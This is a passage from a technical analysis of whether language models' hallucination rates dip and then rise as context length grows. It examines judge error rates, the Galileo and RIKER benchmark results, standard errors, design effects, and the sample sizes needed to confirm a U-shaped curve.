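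Some of these changes are probably noise. Each of the two longer lengths has only 50 faithful summaries, and the sharp rise for GPT-5.2-chat comes from passing 35 of them at 100,000 tokens instead of 41 at 64,000. DeepSeek-v3's sensitivity fell from 58% to 36% between the shortest and longest texts, more than chance would easily explain, while its specificity rose from 93% to 98%. If a model's true hallucination rate tripled from 5% to 15% over that range, the rate measured by DeepSeek-v3 would fall from 9.6% to 7.1%.

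Checking a long summary of a novel is much harder than checking one rent figure, so judges of short answers should make fewer errors than judges of long summaries. Errors also depend on how testers set up the judge. At 64,000 tokens, putting the summary before the novel instead of after it cut Claude's specificity from 62% to 24%. DeepSeek-v3's specificity fell from 98% to 16% when it checked the summary piece by piece, because one false alarm failed the whole summary. GPT-5.2-chat lost only two percentage points with the same method.

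Stronger judges may lose less accuracy as length increases. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 picked the better of two responses about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, while a small judge, Kev-4B, fell from 78% to 44%. The 44% figure comes from nine items, and choosing the better response is a different task from spotting a hallucination.

### When the answer key is wrong

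Answer keys avoid these reading errors, but the format of the model's answers can change with length. A strict program marks an answer wrong if the key has "$2,400" and the model writes "twenty-four hundred dollars", or if the model leaves "Ltd" off the landlord's name. These mismatches raise the measured hallucination rate at every length if they are equally common throughout, but they make it rise with length if the model follows format instructions less closely in long prompts. When the lease doesn't contain the answer, a program that accepts only "N/A" would count "The lease does not mention a deposit" as a fabrication.

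Coherence loss, or looping output, can also distort how the measured hallucination rate changes with context length. Suppose a model hallucinates on 4 of 100 questions at both a shorter and a longer context length, and loops on 6 others at the longer one. A program that counts every response as a hallucination unless it is correct or an abstention will report 4% at the shorter length and 10% at the longer one.

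Judges can fail in the same way. In *LongNovel*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% at 64,000 and 100,000 tokens because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of giving a verdict, and the benchmark counts a missing verdict as wrong. Tests differ in how they handle failures. *HalluMix* has no Azure results for 304 of its longest examples, which probably raises that system's score. *To Jev or Not to Jev* gives two judges 0% at 64,000 tokens because the items exceeded their context windows. FaithJudge's leaderboard counts a model's invalid responses as hallucinations.

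### Measuring the scorer at each length

Testers who know a scorer's error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the measured rate of 13.5% in the invented example, this correction gives (13.5% − 10%) / 70%, or 5%, which is correct. But it works only with the specificity for long texts. With the short-text figures, the result is (13.5% − 3%) / 77%, or 13.6%, so the false rise remains.

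Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem. On a set of biology questions, the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than another's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The error from sharing a correction grows as the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, approaches zero.

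Estimating the error rates requires many human labels at every length. With 100 supported answers, a specificity of 97% has a margin of error of about 3 points, more than half of the 5% true rate in the example. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 1,100 supported answers. People also make mistakes with long sources. Chen and colleagues found that their trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so they collected up to six labels per item. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) collected 160 hours of human annotation to check their scorer on legal cases that often exceed 100,000 tokens.

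Inserting known errors into good answers saves labelling work, but it can make a scorer look better than it is. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector had an F1 score of 0.996 on hallucinations a model was asked to write, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two sets of naturally occurring ones. It might be better to give a judge the documents, have it score real responses to RIKER's questions, and compare its verdicts with the database. That would test the judge on natural errors at any length, but only for invented documents, so it would still need a human check on real ones.

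For each context length, a study should report the scorer's sensitivity and specificity against human labels, the number of answers people labeled, and how it counted responses that received no verdict.

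## Reports of a U-shape and what later data showed

Two published sets of results appear to show hallucination falling and then rising as the context grows. The company Galileo used different questions and a different scoring method at short lengths than at longer ones. Roig scored every response the same way but had only about 11 absent-answer probes at the shortest length. When Roig repeated the experiment with many more probes, most of the U-shapes disappeared.

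### Galileo's three length ranges

Galileo's *LLM Hallucination Index* (2024) scored 22 models on how closely their answers kept to the supplied text. A score of 1 means every answer passed. Short contexts had fewer than 5,000 tokens, medium ones 5,000 to 25,000, and long ones 40,000 to 100,000. The index calls medium lengths the "sweet spot for most LLMs". *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, repeated this result and suggested that developers might give models more context than seems necessary.

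| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

All five models scored higher at medium length than at short length. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku then scored lower at long length, which would make their error rates U-shaped.

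The improvement from short to medium context probably comes from a change of test. According to Galileo's *Methodology*, the short-context questions came from four public datasets and two private ones. Some of these are hard even when the text is short. DROP requires arithmetic on facts in a paragraph, HotpotQA requires combining several documents, and ConvFinQA requires multi-step calculations about company finances. Galileo scored the answers with ChainPoll, which prompts GPT-4o several times to judge whether the supplied text supports a response.

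For medium and long contexts, Galileo used company annual reports instead. It picked one passage, wrote a question that the passage answers, and placed the passage at 20 positions in each of nine context lengths. A language model then checked whether the response contained the right answer. Galileo's general description of scoring mentions only ChainPoll, so the two methods may overlap. Looking up one figure is easier than calculating one, so a model could score higher at medium length even if longer contexts did not help it answer any question.

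Galileo also wanted lookup questions that models would always answer correctly in a short context, so that any errors would show the effect of length. The error rate on such questions starts near zero, so it can hardly fall. Claude 3 Haiku's scores on the lookup test alone would fall from about 1.00 in a short context to 0.96 and then 0.70 as the context lengthens.

The lookup scores aren't hallucination rates either. Galileo's *A Ranking & Evaluation Framework For LLM Hallucinations*, the index's web page, includes responses to a question about NVIDIA's staff turnover, which was 2.7%. One model said the documents did not give the figure, and Mistral Large answered 5.3%. A check for the right answer marks both wrong, although only Mistral Large's answer is a hallucination.

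Galileo also tested few questions and few models at the longer lengths. It describes a single planted passage with a single question, so a medium score of 1.00 may mean that a model answered one question correctly 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Flash had trouble only at 80,000 tokens. Its average of 0.92 implies about 14 correct answers out of 20 at that length and 20 out of 20 at 100,000. The index lists results for all 22 models at short length, 15 at medium and seven at long, mainly because many models had small context windows. Four of those seven scored 1.00 at both medium and long lengths.

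### Qwen3 Next in the first RIKER study

Roig's RIKER benchmark uses the same kinds of document, question and scoring at every length, so it avoids Galileo's change of method. In Roig's first study, Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B fabricated answers to 40.9% of the probes at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. Five more of the 11 models tested at all three lengths had their lowest rate at 128,000.

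Roig suspected that the high rate at 32,000 tokens came from having too few questions. The three lengths had 110, 301 and 525 questions, and about a tenth of them were probes. The published rates are consistent with 11, 30 and 55 probes, each asked eight times. On those counts, Qwen3 Next fabricated 36 of 88 responses at 32,000 tokens, 23 of 240 at the middle length and 67 of 440 at the longest. Four probes that always led to a fabrication, and a fifth that did so half the time, would produce the 40.9% rate at 32,000 tokens.

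The U-shape in six of the 11 curves could be a coincidence, because all the models answered the same 11 probes. If a few of these happened to be hard, they would have raised many models' rates at 32,000 tokens, and every affected curve would dip at 128,000. Models with similar training may also make mistakes on the same questions, and five of the six curves come from Qwen3 models. Two of those five models are almost the same, since one is an FP8 copy of the other, Qwen3 235B-A22B, that stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory.

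GLM 4.5 answered all 11 probes correctly, so they were not hard for every model. Of the 24 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 13 fabricated more at the longer length and 11 fabricated less. This nearly even split is consistent with the choice of probes mattering more than context length.

To check whether the results depended on the particular documents, Roig generated three more document sets at 128,000 tokens and ran four models on them. Overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for the best two models. But probes made up only a tenth of the questions, so this check could easily miss a large change in fabrication. A 15-point change in the fabrication rate would move overall accuracy by just 1.5 points.

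### Replacing the 11 probes with 600

In a better check within the first study, Roig gave ten of the models four new sets of questions, each with 150 probes and 150 questions about facts in the documents, and ran every set eight times. Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to 19.9% of the new probes, about half its rate on the original 11.

Roig gives the context length of this expanded test as 128,000 tokens in his text but 32,000 in his table of experiments. The token counts support the table. The test used 2.64 billion input tokens for 96,000 responses (ten models, four sets of 300 questions and eight runs), an average of 27,500 tokens per response. The same calculation for the main experiment gives about 27,200 at the nominal 32,000 and 98,100 at the nominal 128,000.

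The next table covers the five models that took the expanded test and also ran at all three lengths in the main experiment.

| Model | 32,000, 11 probes | Expanded test, 600 probes | 128,000, 30 probes | 200,000, 55 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 34.1% | 15.5% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B FP8 | 33.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
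| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 22.9% | 78.6% |

If the expanded test did use 32,000 tokens, its rates are better estimates for that length than the ones from 11 probes. With these rates, the U-shaped curves of both versions of Qwen3 235B become steady rises, and Qwen3 Coder 480B changes from a steady rise to a shallow U. Qwen3 Next still has a U, but its first drop shrinks from 31 points to 10. If the test used 128,000 tokens instead, Qwen3 Next's rate would fall from 40.9% to 19.9% to 15.2%, with no U.

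Fabrication rates vary a lot even with 150 probes. Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 11.2% of the probes in one of the four sets and 18.5% in another, although both sets covered the same documents. That 7.3-point gap is larger than the 4.5-point rise between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens that forms the right side of the model's U in the main experiment.

### The same models in the larger study

Roig's larger study, from March 2026, used many more probes. He does not report the number, but the published rates are consistent with 180 probes at 128,000 tokens and 233 at 200,000, each asked eight times. Many rates at 32,000 tokens are consistent with 63 probes, but Qwen3 Next's 7.04% would mean 71 fabrications in 1,008 responses, which requires 126 probes unless the figure is an average over two servers.

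The table compares the two studies' rates at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, in that order. The first study used a temperature of 0.4 throughout, while the larger study's figures are each model's lowest rate at any temperature.

| Model | First study | Larger study | Shape in the larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 40.9 → 9.6 → 15.2% | 7.04 → 7.99 → 10.25% | Rises |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2 → 22.9 → 78.6% | 7.04 → 13.75 → 69.53% | Rises |
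| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8 → 15.8 → 24.1% | 12.20 → 16.88 → 27.52% | Rises |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 34.1 → 20.0 → 24.5% | 19.84 → 22.08 → 33.15% | Rises |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.4 → 47.1 → 48.9% | 28.08 → 38.82 → 43.29% | Rises |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 68.2 → 61.7 → 61.8% | 40.18 → 43.82 → 47.21% | Rises |
| GLM 4.7 | Not tested | 16.27 → 10.42 → 46.73% | U |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B FP8 | 33.0 → 21.7 → 25.5% | 23.31 → 21.81 → 32.94% | U, dip of 1.5 points |
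| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 45.5 → 47.1 → 43.6% | 36.11 → 35.07 → 41.04% | U, dip of 1.0 point |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.2 → 32.5 → 33.0% | 25.30 → 29.79 → 26.02% | Peaks at 128,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4 → 45.4 → 52.3% | 44.44 → 52.22 → 52.09% | Rises, then level |

Only one of the six U-shapes from the first study appeared again. The hallucination rate of the FP8 copy of Qwen3 235B dipped by 1.5 points, while the full-precision version's rate rose throughout. The two versions had similar rates at every length, so their different shapes are probably due to chance. Qwen3 30B-A3B had a small peak at 128,000 tokens in the first study and a small dip there in the second.

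In the larger study, which used more probes, fabrication rates usually increased with context length. They rose steadily for six of the 11 models, including the three whose rates rose steadily in the first study. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at the longer length and seven fabricated less, compared with a near-even split in the first study.

Small sample size does not fully explain the change in Qwen3 Next's results. Its 19.9% in the expanded test came from 600 probes, yet its lowest rate at 32,000 tokens in the larger study was 7.04%. The documents and questions were new, and the software running the model may also have changed. In the larger study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 14.38% of the probes on one type of server and 6.35% on another at the same length and temperature. Roig suspects that different versions of that software caused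 the gap. Testing different lengths on different versions could by itself bend the curve, so all lengths should be tested on the same version.

### The dip that remains

Only GLM 4.7 dipped substantially in the larger study. Its fabrication rate fell by almost six points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then rose by 36 points.

At the temperatures that gave the best overall accuracy, GLM 4.7's rates were 17.56%, 10.49% and 46.73%, almost the same as its lowest rates at each length, so choosing the lowest rates did not create this dip. Easier probes at 128,000 tokens probably do not explain the dip by themselves either, because eight of the other ten models did worse at that length and the other two improved by at most 1.5 points. A few probes at 32,000 tokens could still have been hard for GLM 4.7 in particular.

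No independent replication of this result is available. Lewis's update to the benchmark includes GLM 4.7, but its scores at 32,000 tokens are identical to Roig's (95.3% on single-document questions and 81.2% on questions that combine documents), so the update probably reuses Roig's runs. GLM 4.7's single-document accuracy fell from 95.3% at 32,000 tokens to 87.3% at 128,000, so the model did not improve in general at the longer length. If the dip is real, it concerns only the model's ability or willingness to report that a fact is missing.

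For the property firm, the dip would matter less than the later rise. Increasing the context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens would prevent about six fabrications per 100 questions about missing clauses, but increasing it further to 200,000 would add about 36.

### Newer models

The newer models in Lewis's update fabricate so rarely on RIKER that their rates have little room to dip. The table shows their fabrication rates, calculated from their published accuracy on the probes. All four models ran with reasoning on.

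| Model | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.5% | 2.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 both meet the definition of a U, but Kimi's dip is only 0.1 percentage points. If the update used 126 probes at 32,000 tokens, two probes that GPT-5.4 always got wrong would account for its entire 1.6%.

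Averaged over the models in the update, accuracy on the probes was 2.79% lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and 9.78% lower at 200,000. Average accuracy therefore did not dip at 128,000 and then recover, and most of the loss came after that length. Lewis notes that many models stayed level or improved slightly as the context grew.

### Weak models that fabricated less

Three of the weakest models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 in both of Roig's studies.

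| Model | First study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 59.1 → 39.6% | 43.06 → 34.44% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 81.8 → 45.0% | 52.58 → 49.24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.5 → 32.9% | 47.35 → 28.33% |

These could be the left side of a U, but none of the three could take prompts of 200,000 tokens.

A fall in both studies is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Roig tested 23 models at these two lengths in both studies. At the longer length, 11 fabricated less in the first study and 6 did in the second. If the two results were unrelated, about three models would be expected to fabricate less both times. Four did: the three discussed above and the FP8 copy of Qwen3 235B. The size of the falls is more convincing, at least for Granite Small and Llama 3.2 1B, whose fabrication rates dropped by about 9 and 19 points in the larger study.

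If the falls in the measured fabrication rate are real, the most likely cause is that the models abstained more often. Garbled or irrelevant responses to RIKER's probes count as fabrications and would raise the rate, so only more abstentions can lower it. Looping output is also an unlikely cause, because Roig found that probes rarely triggered it.

A weak model might abstain more in a long context because it can no longer find anything that looks like an answer. It would then also abstain on questions whose answers are in the documents. The two Granite models' results in the first study fit this pattern. Granite Small's accuracy on single-document questions fell from 63.2% to 54.0%, and Granite Micro's from 38.9% to 25.7%.

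The d′ measure used earlier helps separate caution from better judgment. In the expanded test, Granite Small correctly answered 67.5% of the questions about stated facts and fabricated answers to 54.5% of the probes, for a d′ of 0.34. At 128,000 tokens in the main experiment, the figures were 54.0% and 39.6%, for a d′ of 0.36. If the expanded test used 32,000 tokens, the model was more cautious at the longer length but hardly any better at telling stated facts from absent ones.

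Llama 3.2 1B's results are harder to interpret because it could barely do the task at either length. In the first study, it answered 4.5% of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 7.8% at 128,000. In the larger study, it was the only one of 26 models whose overall accuracy improved at 128,000 tokens, from 24.80% to 28.60%. Probes made up about a third of the questions, so fabricating 19 points less often would add about 6 points to overall accuracy, more than the 3.8 points it gained. Roig considers the gain more likely to be noise.

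Not every weak model followed this pattern. Granite 4.0 Tiny and Llama 3.2 3B fabricated more at 128,000 tokens in both studies, while Llama 3.1 8B fabricated more in the first and less in the second. Measuring how often each model responded "Unknown" to questions that the documents do answer would test the explanation directly. If that rate rose along with correct abstentions on the probes, the firm would gain little from the lower fabrication rate, because the model would also fail to report rents that are in the leases.

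## How many questions it takes to confirm a U-shape

Suppose the property firm asks its model about 20 missing clauses, and the model invents three answers with a short prompt and two with a longer one. The fabrication rate falls from 15% to 10%, but one different answer would have erased the drop. The dip in GLM 4.7's curve is about the same size, at nearly six percentage points, and its credibility depends mainly on how many different questions the model was asked.

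### The standard error of a rate

If a model fabricates answers to a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of that rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate over the whole pool. For a rate of 10% on 100 questions, it is 3 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

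To compare rates at two context lengths with different questions, testers combine the two standard errors and divide the difference by the result:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the true rates are equal, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant.

These formulas are unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and remains accurate for small samples.

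### Why repeated answers count for less

Roig ran every question eight times. A second answer to the same question tells the firm more about that question but nothing about other missing clauses. The design effect measures how much the repeats overstate the sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0, fabrications are spread at random across questions, and each answer counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, the model either fabricates every answer to a question or none of them, so eight answers provide no more information than one. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect.

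The 11 probes at 32,000 tokens in Roig's first study produced 88 responses, which are equivalent to between 11 and 88 independent observations. Qwen3 Next's rate of 40.9% has a standard error of 5.2 points if all 88 responses are independent and 14.8 points if only the 11 probes are. With 11 observations, the Wilson interval runs from 18% to 68%.

Roig's expanded test, which probably used the same context length, shows that the standard error based on the 11 probes is more realistic than the one based on all 88 responses. With 600 new probes, the rate was 19.9%, or 21 points lower. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors if we count probes, but four if we count responses, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

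Miller warns against pooling all the answers to compute a standard error. In Miller's simple case, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ, the correlation between answers to the same question, 1/3. Eight answers to one question then give as much information as single answers to 2.4 questions, and no number of repeats gives more than single answers to three.

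The expanded test also gives a rough estimate of ρ for RIKER. Each of its four sets of 150 probes produced 1,200 responses, or eight per probe. Dividing the variance of a model's four fabrication rates by the variance expected from 1,200 independent responses estimates the design effect. This averages about 2.6 over the ten models Roig tested, which implies a ρ of about 0.23. At that ρ, eight answers to one question provide about as much information as one answer to each of three questions.

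This estimate could be well off. Four rates are too few to measure a variance well, and the results for individual models range from 0.05 to 8.6. The models also answered the same probes about the same documents. If the four sets had the same mix of question types, they would resemble each other more than random samples do, and the estimate would be too low.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. Correct standard errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3 to 6.

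### The two disputed curves

For Qwen3 Next's rise from 9.6% to 15.2% in the first study, counting all 240 and 440 responses gives a standard error of

√(0.096 × 0.904 / 240 + 0.152 × 0.848 / 440) = 2.6 percentage points

The 5.6-point rise is then 2.2 standard errors (z = 2.2), which is significant. Counting only the 30 and 55 probes raises the standard error to 7.2 points and lowers z to 0.8. The table gives the absolute value of z for each arm of the two curves.

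| Change in fabrication rate | Distinct probes | z if all responses are independent | z with a design effect of 2.6 | z if each probe counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next, 40.9% to 9.6% | 11 and 30 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 Next, 9.6% to 15.2% | 30 and 55 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM 4.7, 16.27% to 10.42% | 126 and 180 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| GLM 4.7, 10.42% to 46.73% | 180 and 233 | 25.8 | 15.9 | 9.1 |

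The probe counts are inferred from the published percentages. GLM 4.7's 16.27% also fits 63 probes, which would lower the three values of z for its dip to 3.2, 2.0 and 1.1. Roig promises to release the raw outputs, which would confirm the probe counts and allow a direct estimate of ρ.

Qwen3 Next's results don't confirm a U-shape, because even a ρ of 0.04 makes the rise at longer contexts insignificant. GLM 4.7's rise is clear at any probe count, so its U-shape depends on whether the dip before it is significant. With 126 probes at the shortest length, the dip is significant if ρ is below about 0.5. With 63 probes, ρ must be below about 0.24, which is close to the rough estimate for RIKER. These thresholds also don't correct for GLM 4.7 being one of many models tested.

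### When a model never fabricates

If a model fabricates nothing, the formula for the standard error gives zero, as if the rate were known exactly. A better guide is the upper limit calculated earlier for VeyraBench, which for *n* independent questions is close to

3 / n

The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is close to −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n. For VeyraBench's 20 questions per length, 3/n gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

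GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing on the 11 probes in Roig's first study, but if each probe counts once, that result is still consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 27%. On the 600 new probes, its rate was 2.1%.

A zero in the middle of a curve is therefore weak evidence of a dip. If the firm's model fabricates answers to 2 of 20 probes with a short prompt, none with a medium one and 2 with a long one, the upper confidence limit on the medium prompt's fabrication rate is still higher than the 10% observed at either end. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 distinct probes with no fabrications.

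### Sample sizes

The number of distinct questions needed at each length is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value z_α is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. The value z_β sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. To tell 15% from 10% with 80% power, the firm needs

n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

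questions at each length, with a different set at each. The next table applies the formula to other differences, including some from the published curves.

| Difference to detect | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 10% | 680 | 910 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 3,100 |
| 16.27% and 10.42% (GLM 4.7's dip) | 530 | 700 |
| 23.31% and 21.81% (dip for the FP8 copy of Qwen3 235B) | 12,000 | 16,000 |
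| 0.4% and 0.7% (GPT-5.4's rise after 128,000 tokens) | 9,500 | 13,000 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions required, so no test of this kind so far has been large enough to confirm a dip of one or two percentage points. Changes are also hard to confirm in models with low hallucination rates. A drop from 2% to 1% halves the number of fabrications, but confirming it takes more than three times as many questions as distinguishing 15% from 10%.

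Confirming a U means detecting both the fall and the rise. If each test has 80% power, the chance of detecting both would be 64% if the tests were independent, and is slightly higher because both use the hallucination rate at the middle length. With 90% power, each test misses a real effect 10% of the time, so the chance of confirming a real U is at least 80%. The significance threshold for each test can stay at 5%, because falsely confirming a U requires a false positive in at least one test.

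A study must include enough probes to detect the smaller of the U-shape's two changes, the initial dip or the later rise. For GLM 4.7, about 30 probes per length would confirm the rise with 90% power, but confirming the dip would take 700.

### Asking the same questions at every length

These sample sizes assume different questions at each length. If the firm asks the same questions at both lengths, questions that are hard at both no longer add noise to the comparison. The standard error of the difference becomes

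SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

where *b* is the share of questions that lead to a fabrication only at the shorter length and *c* the share that do so only at the longer one.

Suppose that out of 1,000 probes, 69 lead to a fabrication at both lengths, 81 only at the shorter one and 31 only at the longer one. The rates are again 15% and 10%, and the correlation between outcomes at the two lengths is about 0.5. The firm now needs about 340 probes for 80% power and 460 for 90%, half as many as before. The reduction depends on the correlation and is largest when every probe that leads to a fabrication at the longer length also does so at the shorter one. In that case, about 150 probes are enough.

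Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Both works pair the answers of two models, but the same mathematics applies to one model at two context lengths. When each question has several answers at each length, the tester should average them before comparing the lengths question by question.

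Pairing by length requires nested document sets, in which the longer prompt contains everything in the shorter one. If a probe asks about a pet clause that a lease doesn't have, the lease must be in the smallest set, and if it asks about a non-existent company, that company must be missing from the largest. Nesting also rules out the possibility that one length got harder probes by chance. That imbalance probably produced most of the U-shapes in Roig's first study.

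### Tests for a U

A common way to look for a U is to fit a parabola to the rates:

rate = a + bL + cL²

Here L is the context length. A significantly positive *c* means the curve bends upward, but a rate that rises slowly and then quickly also bends upward.

In the larger study, for example, GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose with context length, from 7.04% to 13.75% to 69.53%. The parabola through those three points falls from 7.04% at 32,000 tokens to 0.4% at about 72,000 and then climbs, so the fit suggests a deep U even though the measured rates only rose.

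In 2010 the economists Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum proposed a stricter test, which requires the fitted curve to slope significantly downward at the shortest length and significantly upward at the longest. This rejects many curves that bend upward without turning, but the slopes usually come from a fitted parabola, so a poor fit can make the test wrong. For GLM 4.6, the fitted slope at 32,000 tokens is about four standard errors below zero, even if each probe counts only once, so the test would confirm a U that isn't in the data.

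The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test in 2018 to avoid this problem. It splits the data at a break point, fits a straight line to each side and requires the first line to slope significantly down and the second significantly up. The lines measure only the average direction on each side, so the test doesn't assume the curve is a parabola. Simonsohn's procedure chooses the break point to give more data to the weaker line. With three lengths, the break can only be at the middle one, so the test compares the middle rate with the rate at each end. GLM 4.6 fails the test because its first line slopes up.

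Another approach is to test the data against a monotonic curve, one that never falls. This means finding the best-fitting such curve, simulating many datasets from it and counting how often they depart from a rising curve by as much as the real data do. For GLM 4.7, that curve has the same rate, 12.8%, at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. By the normal approximation, a dip as large as the observed one would appear in about 7% of simulations if each probe counts once, and in about 0.5% with a design effect of 2.6.

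To establish a U, the tester must reject a curve that never falls and also show that the rate rises after the dip. The second step is needed because a rate that rises and then falls would also lead to rejection in the first. Of these methods, the two-lines test and the monotonic fit suit hallucination rates best, since nobody has a good theory of what shape the curve should have.

### Locating the turning point

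With only three lengths, any estimate of the turning point depends on the curve that the analyst chooses to draw through the points.

A parabola fitted to GLM 4.7's fabrication rates has its minimum at about 89,000 tokens. Fitting the same rates against the logarithm of length is just as reasonable, but it moves the minimum to about 67,000 tokens and predicts an impossible fabrication rate of −9% there. Both parabolas pass exactly through the three measured points, so no data are left over to reveal a bad fit.

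To find the context length with the lowest hallucination rate to within a factor of two, a test needs lengths that each double the last, with at least one or two on either side of the minimum. The shortest should be well below 32,000 tokens, since a company that retrieves a few passages per question rarely sends prompts that long.

### Searching many models for a dip

GLM 4.7 stands out partly because Roig tested many models. If no model's rate truly changed between two lengths, 11 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 43% chance of producing at least one significant difference. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 11 models z must exceed 2.84 instead of 1.96. GLM 4.7's dip meets this threshold if all responses are independent, but not if the design effect is 2.6.

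The update by Lewis covers 54 model versions at all three lengths. Nineteen of them had their lowest fabrication rate at the middle length, 128,000 tokens, but this is weak evidence for a U-shape. If every curve were flat and only noise separated the three rates, about a third of the versions, or 18, would have their lowest rate there.

The 19 are also not independent, because they are versions of only 11 models, some run with and without reasoning or at different numerical precisions, and they all answered the same probes. Three versions of Qwen3.5 27B dipped, as did three of Qwen3.5 35B and three of Gemma 4 31B. The cause could be a real tendency in these models, or a few probes at 32,000 tokens that were hard for all of them.

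In the update, GLM 4.7's rate falls from 17.6% to 13.6%, a dip of four points instead of nearly six. Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning has the next largest dip, falling from 8.2% to 4.8% before rising to 7.4%. Testing on new probe questions is the best way to check either model, because a dip caused by the original ones would probably disappear.

### A study that could settle the question

A study with about 2,000 new probes per model could confirm or rule out dips of the size reported so far. It should name its models and its analysis in advance. Four open-weight models would be good candidates: GLM 4.7, which has the largest dip; Qwen3 Next, whose U-shape disappeared; and Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which dipped in several versions.

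RIKER's generator can produce 200 separate document collections. Each would have seven nested sizes, of about 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The documents that the questions are about would be in the smallest size and stay at the same relative position in every prompt. Using many collections matters because questions about the same documents may succeed or fail together. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even standard errors that account for this grouping were unreliable in small samples.

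Each collection would have ten probes whose answers are absent from the documents and five questions whose answers are present, for a total of 2,000 probes and 1,000 answerable questions. The model would answer all of them at every context length, with a prompt that permits "Unknown". Testers would use the answerable questions to check whether the model fabricates less only because it abstains more. They would count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and looping output separately.

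The number of probes is set by Qwen3.5 27B, whose hallucination rate rises only 2.6 points after 128,000 tokens. Testing four models at an overall significance level of 5% means testing each at 1.25%. With 90% power and a correlation of 0.5 between lengths, detecting that rise takes about 1,200 paired probes. The other 800 of the 2,000 probes allow for a design effect of about 1.6 from probes that share a collection.

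One answer per question is enough for the main test. For the same number of tokens, asking a new question always adds at least as much information as repeating an old one, and RIKER can easily generate more questions. The temperature and server software must be the same at every context length.

A pilot on thirty more collections, with 300 probes and two answers to each question, would estimate ρ and the correlation between lengths. It would also determine the three lengths to use for each model: the apparent minimum and the highest point on either side. Choosing these lengths from the main data would bias the result toward a U-shape, because the lowest of several noisy rates tends to be low partly by luck.

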